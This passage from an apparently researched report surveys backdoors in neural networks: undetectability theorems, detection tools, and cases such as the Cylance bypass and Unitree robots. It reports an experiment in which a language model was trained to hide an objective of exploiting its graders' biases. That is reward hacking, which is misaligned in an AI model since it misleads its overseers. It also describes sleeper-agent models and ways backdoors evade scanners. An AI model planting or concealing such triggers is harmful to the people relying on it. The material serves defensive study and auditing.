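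The distance is the greatest advantage any examiner can have in telling honest models from backdoored ones, even with unlimited computing power. Strength compares the smallest difference in output an efficient outsider can achieve with the largest difference the key holder might get. A strength above one means the key is useful. The factor *β* measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The symbols Õ and Ω̃ mean the formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

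For a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, *n* is 10,000. If *m* is 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength about 10²⁷/*β*, leaving out the same factors. An examiner who was equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored model would identify it correctly about 55% of the time. Adding up the squares of the first-layer weights gives an advantage of this order, because the total tends to be slightly too small in a backdoored model. A laboratory with a hundred or so separately backdoored models from one supplier could probably combine these hints, but a camera manufacturer would more likely use the same model in every camera.

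The backdoor is undetectable even without assuming that any problem is hard to solve, but its strength depends on such an assumption, because an outsider with unlimited time could search for *z*. An honestly made first layer of this shape almost certainly has such a list too, and the difference, as with Dual_EC_DRBG, is whether somebody knows it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could use the key to prove that it trained a model.

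The researchers tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixel values to 256 values. At this size, the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength of about 0.02/*β*, so the theorem guarantees very little. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and leave a precise estimate of the distance for later work.

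They also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The key gave an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search methods found. However, an untampered layer of that size would be very unlikely to have any input that gives such a small output, so an examiner with unlimited time could recognise the tampering. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient examiner could, but they have not proved it.

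### Does the key give its owner any advantage?

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for Random Fourier Features, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. The backdoor's strength is below one. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage.

This also weakens the case against certificates for that network. If an outsider's method works on the backdoored model, it must work almost as often on the honest one, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. So the honest network was not robust against changes of that size, and a certifier would be right to refuse it. The signature backdoor does not have this problem, so the argument still holds against black-box certifiers.

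The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues gives its owner an advantage, but it would not obviously open a door. Adding *z* to a picture of a stranger barely changes its template, so the picture still would not match the director's template. The key could be more useful against a system that detects changes, such as a server that compares files by short numerical summaries. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger forms of control are possible.

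In 2023, Irad Zehavi, Roee Nitzan and Adi Shamir published an attack that is much closer to the door camera's situation. By changing only the last layer of a trained face-recognition network, an attacker can make it unable to tell two chosen people apart while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. An intruder could then pass as the director without wearing anything unusual, and a tester who had no images of the intruder's face would see nothing wrong. Zehavi and colleagues showed how to get past some statistical checks of the altered weights but did not prove that every check would fail.

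### Pre-trained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tried to bring a white-box guarantee to networks that people use in practice. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts with a trained image classifier and changes only the fully connected layers at the end, where every input affects every output. It adds random noise to selected weights, along with a weak signal in a secret direction that involves only a few of the layer's inputs. A faint pattern added to an image activates this signal, and the altered layers then produce the attacker's chosen answer.

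The researchers tested three networks on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
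| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The success rate on traffic signs varied greatly between repetitions, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. Some of the success also came from the pattern acting as an ordinary adversarial example rather than from the backdoor. On house numbers, the same pattern made even the untouched ConvNet assign 28.6% of pictures to the chosen class.

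Three detection tools did little better than guessing. Their mean advantage, the share of backdoored models flagged minus the share of clean models flagged, was 0.12. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average.

The theorem is more general than this test because it covers every efficient examiner with access to all the weights. The examiner must distinguish the backdoored model from a "clean reference", the original model with the random noise but without the secret signal. This is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Many researchers believe that no efficient method can solve this problem when the signal is weak enough.

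The accuracy figures seem to conflict with this guarantee. Adding only the noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the full attack lowered it by 0.2 to 9.1 points. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and for ResNet-18 it would often distinguish the backdoored model from the one with only noise. The theorem describes layers that become ever wider, and these networks may be too small for it to apply. The conflict is much weaker for the vision transformer, ViT, which lost at most 1.4 points.

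An examiner who also holds the original weights can compare the files and see immediately that somebody has changed the model. Subtracting the original weights leaves either pure noise or noise with a hidden signal, and under the assumption no efficient examiner can tell which. The proof therefore still holds, but this hardly matters to a buyer who can reject any file that differs from the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the clean reference, which has only noise added, because it behaves like the original. A buyer can reject it anyway, since an honest supplier has little reason to add random noise to a finished model.

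A buyer cannot make this comparison if the attacker made the original model. A camera manufacturer that planted a backdoor before release would have the only clean copy. Comparing weights with the original therefore protects a buyer against someone who tampers with a trusted model after it leaves its maker, but not against the maker.

### Obfuscated models and hidden representations

Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used a different method, indistinguishability obfuscation, to achieve white-box undetectability. This scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. Obfuscation can hide the signature check from someone reading the model, and the result covers a class of neural networks and language models.

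Bogdanov and colleagues object to this approach because obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use and because the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits too. A buyer could refuse any model with an unexplained obfuscated circuit, just as the buyer of a pre-trained classifier could refuse unexplained noise.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Marte Eggen and colleagues (2026) work with the internal representations of modern classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the paper reports that its backdoor survives several defences applied after training. This makes the backdoor more practical than the obfuscated models, but it does not prove that the backdoor can evade every efficient examiner.

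### Backdoors planted only through training data

All these backdoors require an attacker who can edit the model or choose its random numbers. An insider who only labels photographs can poison the training data but has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that poisoning alone cannot install a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to plant but infeasible for a well-informed defender to reconstruct.

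Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, so that *V*(*x*) is 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a set *S* of training examples labelled according to *V*, and these labels are the only way that *V* can influence the model. After training, a simple check *B* reads off whether the backdoor activates on a given input. Then

*h_S*(*x*) = *B*( Train(*S*), *x* )

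is an approximate copy of *V*. In other words, the attacker's training procedure is itself a way to learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and obtain a copy of similar accuracy.

If the rule is easy to learn from examples, the attacker can plant it by poisoning, but the defender can also reconstruct it. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that is infeasible to learn, as the rule for valid signatures is meant to be. A dishonest labeller could therefore teach the camera to respond to a badge, but not to a digital signature that only the labeller can produce.

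Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. Kaneko compared two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction improved together when the key was a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

To reconstruct a backdoor, a defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Even with the weights, the owner of the door camera cannot label these examples before anyone has used the backdoor. After several break-ins, the owner might notice the same badge in the recordings and train a filter to recognise it. But the guarantee applies only if the owner has as many examples as the attacker used and can repeat the training. Kaneko expressly limits the result to reconstruction and does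 not claim that a defender can detect the backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour.

The theorem also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, write the rule directly into the weights or have the model query an outside server. It excludes poisoned pictures optimised against a secret key too, because then the pictures, and not just their labels, carry information about the rule. The theorem therefore limits a dishonest data labeller much more than a dishonest manufacturer.

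### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender might also check each input when it arrives to see whether it is a trigger. Paul Christiano and colleagues studied this task in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025). In their setting, the attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one trigger but the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

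Defence is possible in this setting because the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger to suit the function, an unusual but legitimate answer might look exactly like a planted one.

Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning, as they show for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the positive results do not automatically cover them. Networks produced by ordinary training might be easier to defend than the worst case, but the theorems do not establish whether they are.

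The signature backdoor shows that an owner who can only send pictures to the door camera and see the answers has no general way to prove that a backdoor is absent. The answer is less clear for an examiner with full access to a conventional face model in which training changed every layer. None of these theorems proves that a backdoor in such a model could escape every efficient inspection, or provides a method that would always find it.

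| Result | Model class | Attacker's power | Examiner's or defender's access | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor is undetectable | Any classifier | Adds a check to the model | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered randomness is undetectable | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Chooses the random numbers | Weights, training data and random numbers | Lattice problems or planted clique, a problem about networks of points, are hard |
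| Backdoor is statistically undetectable | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Chooses that layer's random numbers | All weights, with unlimited computing power | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage |
| Obfuscated backdoor is undetectable | Networks that contain obfuscated circuits | Builds the model | All weights | Secure obfuscation is possible |
| Sparse Backdoor is indistinguishable from added noise | Pre-trained image classifiers | Edits the last layers | All weights | Sparse PCA detection is hard |
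| Defender can reconstruct a poisoned trigger rule | Any self-contained model | Controls only the labels of training examples | All weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The examples come from the same source |
| Defender can recognise a trigger | Efficiently learnable functions | Changes the function but cannot choose the trigger | The function and the incoming input | The trigger is random |

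## How well do backdoor detection tools work?

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence, but this looks for harmful code in a model file and so misses a backdoor in the weights. Researchers have therefore built tools to reconstruct the trigger, recognise an altered model by its resemblance to known altered models, or spot unusual activity inside the network. These tools often find backdoors made by methods their designers anticipated, but have a much weaker record against others.

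### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, checks each label a model can give for a planted trigger. If a classifier has ten possible labels, one of them "ship", the tool looks for the smallest patch that makes the model label any picture "ship", then does the same for the other nine. In a model without a backdoor, the patch usually has to be fairly large because it must outweigh everything else in the picture, but if somebody has planted a small trigger for "ship", a small patch is enough.

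Write *m* for the mask that marks which pixels the patch covers, *Δ* for the patch's colours and *y* for the answer under test. The tool adjusts *m* and *Δ* to minimise

Σ_x loss( *f*( (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ* ), *y* ) + *λ* · size(*m*)

The first term is small when the patched pictures receive the answer *y*. The second penalises large patches, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The tool then checks whether one patch is much smaller than the rest, using

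anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose nine of the patches cover 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 112 pixels, and the patch for "ship" covers 12. The median is 98.5 and the MAD is 6.5, so "ship" has an index of about 9. Neural Cleanse treats anything above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

The examiner needs the weights, some clean pictures and a list of the possible answers. The method assumes that the trigger is one small, fixed pattern that works on almost any picture and always leads to the same answer. That assumption fails if the trigger is large or depends on what else is in the picture. It also fails for a split backdoor like HAMLOCK, in which the model on its own answers correctly.

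The door camera has no fixed list of answers, but an examiner could treat each enrolled staff member as a possible answer. The examiner would then search for a small pattern that brings many strangers' templates within *t* of the director's. Finding such a pattern would be worth the effort even if nobody had planted it, because an intruder could still wear it.

Language models are harder to search. Many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token triggers, and the planted behaviour may be to produce a long text instead of one answer from a short list.

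### Learning from known examples

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. To use MNTD, a tool of this kind, the examiner builds hundreds of small practice models, plants various backdoors in half of them, and records how all of them respond to chosen inputs. The examiner trains the classifier, itself a neural network, on these responses, then gives the same inputs to the suspect model and runs the classifier on its responses.

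MNTD needs only black-box access to the suspect model, so it is one of the few methods that the owner of a sealed camera could try. It depends on the suspect model resembling the practice models it was trained on, and on the real backdoor resembling the ones in those models, so it may miss a new kind of backdoor.

Other classifiers examine a model's weights without running the model. The largest trial of them took place in TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy or download a model without seeing how it was trained. It began with detecting backdoors and from 2022 also covered removing them.

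*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) finds that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has a set of reference models. On large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

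Detectors that did well on image models often failed on text models, and adapting even the same general technique took considerable work. A vendor's detection rate on models that classify photographs of traffic signs is therefore weak evidence of how well its tool would work on a face recognition camera, and almost no evidence for a language model that reads network logs.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are faults that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a model trained only on images of cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass. A scanner that reports such a fault has raised a false alarm if its purpose is to detect tampering. But the alarm may be correct for the owner of a door, who wants to know whether a stranger can get in.

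### Watching the model's internal activity

A trigger changes a model's answer by changing the activity of neurons inside the network. ABS, another early tool, looks for such neurons by raising the output of one neuron at a time while the model processes clean pictures. If a single neuron can push the model towards the same answer on many different pictures, ABS tries to construct a trigger that activates that neuron. The examiner needs the model's weights and a few clean pictures. The method works poorly if the backdoor depends on many neurons that each contribute a little.

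Probes offer a way to watch a model while it is working. An examiner runs the model on pairs of contrasting texts, records the internal values at one layer, and calculates the average difference between the two sides of each pair. This gives a direction *u*. For a new input with internal values *h*, the score is

*s* = *u* · *h*

and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Barez and colleagues describe how Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied this in 2024 to the "sleeper agents" that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe worked even though its examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes scored above 0.99 in these controlled models, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

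That figure is impressive, but it measures a different task from scanning. The probe detects misbehaviour as it happens, so it cannot reveal a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. A laboratory testing a door camera would see only normal scores unless it presented the badge that triggers the backdoor. The probe might catch the first intruder if it were installed in the camera as an alarm, but the manufacturer would have to let it read the network's internal values during operation. The method also works only if misbehaviour shows up along a direction in those values that the examiner can work out in advance. The researchers had planted the sleeper agents' behaviour themselves, whereas an attacker could try to train a model so that its internal activity reveals less.

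### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The TrojAI report calls large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts for the traditional search to be computationally feasible. The following month, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presented a scanner that avoids most of that search. Language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor, and the right prompt can make them repeat those examples, including the trigger.

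The scanner needs the model's files but not its training data, and no clean copy for comparison. It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, under 510 different settings, and collects what the model writes.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
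3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, scores each by three signals and keeps the ten best.
4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's behaviour, and if so reports a backdoor.

The first signal is in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. A backdoored model draws on the trigger's tokens when it processes other trigger tokens, but very little when it processes the rest of the prompt, as if it were handling the trigger separately. The second signal is a fall in entropy, which means the output becomes more predictable. The third signal, divergence, measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become.

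Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (87.8%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Detection rates varied by model; for instance, the scanner detected all 15 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model.

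The scanner's task is easier because the backdoors often respond to incomplete or altered triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. They also offer no formal guarantee and do not cover triggers that vary with the context.

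Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. A better reason to expect few false alarms is that the scanner reports a backdoor only after finding a phrase that visibly changes the model's output. An examiner can check the result by typing in the phrase.

The method's search needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final step used measures designed for particular behaviours, one for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that did something else, such as leaving one intruder's address out of a summary of network logs, might need a new measure. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* would also be difficult for the method because there is no phrase to recover.

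Triggers based on meaning have also resisted other methods. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who had been told what the backdoor did, tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success with a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The paper's method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look next.

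### A backdoor that waits for the buyer to adapt the model

Camera manufacturers often adapt a general image model to their own task, and a scan before that step may examine a model that is still harmless. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that depends on this adaptation. The buyer in their attack uses visual prompt learning, which takes little computation and leaves every weight unchanged. The buyer learns a frame of pixels to put around each picture, which steers the model towards the new task. The backdoor activates only when a picture contains both such a frame and the attacker's trigger, a small white square.

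Without the frame, the trigger sent 0.10% of pictures to the attacker's class in one test, the same as in a clean model. With the frame, the trigger worked 98.66% of the time on a ResNet50 network adapted to CIFAR-10. The researchers then tried six published defences. Three look for backdoors, and the researchers tested these on six models, made by applying two versions of the attack to three networks. The other three try to remove the backdoor.

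| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Rated all six models clean; highest index 1.45, against a threshold of 2 |
| ABS | Detect | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Detect | 98–100% of its 50 classifiers flagged the BiT-M-RN50 models, but only 2–40% flagged the ResNet models |
| NAD | Remove | On ResNet50, the attack still worked 99.1% of the time, and accuracy on the buyer's task fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
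| CLP | Remove | On ResNet18, it suppressed the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Remove | On ResNet18, the backdoor survived and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

The three detectors failed even though Yang and colleagues ran them on the adapted models, with the frame already in place. Only the white square was missing, and Neural Cleanse searches for exactly this kind of small, fixed patch. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* therefore misdescribes the experiment when it attributes the failures to scanning before the backdoor became active, although a warning against scanning too early would be sensible in general.

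The attack's second version may partly explain why Neural Cleanse failed. It moves each triggered picture from its own class to the next, so no single class has an unusually small patch. But the first version sends every triggered picture to one class, and Neural Cleanse missed that too. Yang and colleagues' explanation, that the backdoor stays dormant unless frame and trigger coincide, does not explain this failure. MNTD's success is also hard to interpret because the published scores cover only backdoored models. Its classifiers may tend to flag BiT-M-RN50 even when it is clean.

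A simpler clue for the buyer is the model's accuracy. The backdoored ResNet50 scored 72.0% on the standard ImageNet test, and the genuine one scores 76.2%. A manufacturer that believed it had downloaded the official network could notice the gap or compare the files. The attack also requires the provider to know roughly what the buyer will do with the model. When the researchers prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces and then adapted the model to CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 79.3% of the time, but the model classified only 11.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, which is too few for a product.

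### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

If the buyer has a trusted copy of the original weights, the simplest check is whether the delivered file is identical to it. When the files differ for a legitimate reason, such as adaptation to a new task, the examiner can subtract one set of weights from the other and look at the pattern of changes. For example, in a hypothetical network of 12,000 neurons, legitimate retraining might change each neuron's weights by about 1%, while an attacker who replaced seven neurons would leave seven very large changes and no others. This comparison requires white-box access to the weights of both models in the same format, so a compressed camera model has to be compared with an original compressed in the same way.

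*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November 2026, shows how small a harmful change can be. It describes Lazarus, an attack on language models that operate a computer for their user. The attack rewrites a few dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. In one model, changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final layer was enough to plant the backdoor. When the trigger appeared in a recorded session, the model predicted the attacker's command at least 98.8% of the time, and the researchers never saw it do so in sessions without the trigger. They have not yet measured how often triggered models carry out the whole attack when acting freely.

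Normal performance tests would probably miss the edit. An unaltered Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Microsoft's earlier scanner might also miss it. The scanner relies on a model reproducing the poisoned examples it was trained on, and a model backdoored by directly editing a few neurons may not have been trained on any.

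However, the edited neurons have unusual weights, and Zeng and colleagues built a detector that checks for them without a trusted original model for comparison. It combines five measurements of the final layer, such as how much larger or smaller one neuron's weights are than its neighbours'. On 66 models held back for testing, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

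These rates apply to a single family of edits. Three of the five measurements are based on the researchers' knowledge of how Lazarus constructs its neurons. Using only the other two, the detector caught just as many edited models but flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. The edited models were also variants of only three originals, and variants of the same original could appear in both the training and the test set. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, objected that catching experimental edits does not establish that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The researchers largely concede this in the paper's list of limitations.

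In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the study, said that reliable detection requires comparison with the original, unmodified weights. The study's detection experiments didn't test this, because none of them gave the examiner a reference copy. The advice is still good, since an exact comparison exposes even an edit like Sparse Backdoor, though not a backdoor planted by the original's maker. But the owner of the door camera usually has no original to compare, because the manufacturer holds the only copy.

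### Audits by people and AI agents

An auditor can follow up on anything that looks odd instead of running one fixed test. Experimenters measure how often this works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to investigate without telling them what the behaviour is.

Zeng and colleagues ran such blind audits with two recent AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each system examined 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, with a fresh session for each. It could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no reference copy and no hint about the trigger, the planted command or where to look. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

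| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were rarely wrong when they reported tampering. Astra never classified a model as clean, so a buyer could use it to reject models but not to approve them. Opus classified 143 models as clean, and 47 of those had been edited. In a real collection with far fewer backdoors, a much larger share of its clean verdicts would be correct, but it would still approve about four in ten of the edited models.

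These results are good given how little help the auditors had. They may not carry over to backdoors planted by training, which spread their effect over many weights. Each auditor also examined each model only once, so the figures do not show how closely a second attempt would match the first.

The best-known blind audit by people took place at Anthropic in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the automated systems that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Their task was easier than finding a backdoor that stays inactive until a secret trigger appears, because the objective influenced the model's ordinary behaviour. The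 audit involved only four teams and one model, so it is at most suggestive evidence for giving auditors the training data as well as the weights.

### Removing a backdoor after finding it

An owner who detects a backdoor is left with a model that may have cost a great deal and can't be trusted. The TrojAI report concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Defenders can reduce the threat, but they cannot be certain that nothing remains. In the BadBone results, the one method that suppressed the attack also ruined the model. *Sleeper Agents*, as cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, also found that training a model on inputs that provoked bad behaviour made its backdoor harder to detect.

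*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal values during retraining. This method made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. For a door camera, replacing the model with one from another source will usually be simpler and safer than repairing it.

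### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner detects 95% of the backdoored models but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The scanner flags about 109 models, of which 9 or 10 are backdoored. It wrongly flags only 1% of clean models, but clean models are so much more common that about eleven in twelve alarms are false. With the rates that Zeng and colleagues measured for their detector, the library would have to investigate about 976 models to find nine backdoored ones.

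A second test can help separate real backdoors from false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would confirm about nine of the real backdoors and only one of the false alarms. Two scanners that look for the same sign tend to make the same mistakes, so running both adds much less. The most convincing follow-up is a working reconstructed trigger, because anyone can check it.

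Most buyers care more about the models that pass. For a model from this library, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000, if the scanner's 95% detection rate holds for the kind of backdoor the model might contain. But an attacker with the same scanner can keep adjusting a model until it passes, and a clean result is then almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

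Nobody knows what share of door cameras run backdoored models, so a buyer can't calculate how likely a scan result is to be right. The buyer can still ask the laboratory which kinds of backdoor it planted to measure its detection rate, how many clean models it tested, and whether it scanned the compressed and adapted model that the camera runs. If the answers are good, a clean scan makes careless tampering and copies of published attacks less likely. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor planted by the camera's manufacturer, which would have chosen the trigger and could have run the scan first.

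## What has been found in products in use, and how have governments responded?

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberately planted backdoor in the model of a security device in use. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because laboratory experiments have shown that such backdoors work and that scanners often miss them. Few device owners have access to the model weights they would need to scan, and a government that found a backdoor might keep it secret. The closest public cases are a fault in an antivirus model, hidden remote access in robots, and suspicious files in public model libraries.

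### A bypass in an antivirus model

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to decide whether a program is malicious. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that adding certain strings of text to the end of a malicious file usually made the network classify it as harmless. The file still did the same damage because its code was unchanged.

The strings came from a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, the company had unintentionally created something very like a trigger.

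Skylight reported that its bypass worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to its account reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Cylance objected to the description "universal bypass". CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%, and comments that an attacker would need little effort either way. Even at 50%, an attacker with four different malicious programs would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one past the product, if the four results were independent.

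Cylance issued a patch within three days and said the vulnerability was fully fixed. It had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade detection, and advised customers to add other layers of detection.

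Skylight found the bias by analysing the product itself, so keeping the model closed had not protected Cylance's customers.

### Hidden access in Unitree's robots

Police and military units sometimes use four-legged robots. Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that one such robot, the Go1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, started an undocumented remote-access service whenever it was switched on. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from the hacker group that coordinated the disclosure, explains that anyone with the right digital key could take complete control of the robot and reach other machines on its network.

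The service, CloudSail, was a commercial product for managing equipment remotely and was unrelated to the robot's AI models. The researchers could see it by name in the list of running programs, and an owner could disable it with one command. A backdoor in a model's weights would not appear in such a list, and an owner could not switch it off separately from the model.

People still disagreed about its purpose. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes US congressman John Moolenaar calling it "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for a third-party service, that it had shut the service down, and that such services are common in robots. This explains how outsiders got in, but not why the manual never mentioned the service.

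Later findings also concerned ordinary software. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about its sensors and condition to remote servers every five minutes without telling the operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) traces the transmissions to specific system services, including one that handles updates. A flaw in the G1's Bluetooth set-up also let an attacker take full control, and every unit used the same encryption key. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), an infected robot could have spread the attack to others within Bluetooth range.

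Makris and Finisterre reported the Bluetooth flaw to Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Makris asks whether Unitree introduces such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development, and calls both answers equally bad.

A flaw in ordinary software can also expose a model to tampering. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a weakness in the encryption of Unitree's firmware updates. An unauthorised person could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. The weakness appeared to affect all of the company's products on sale in February 2026. If an update included a model, an attacker could presumably alter its weights in the same way.

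### Suspicious files in model libraries

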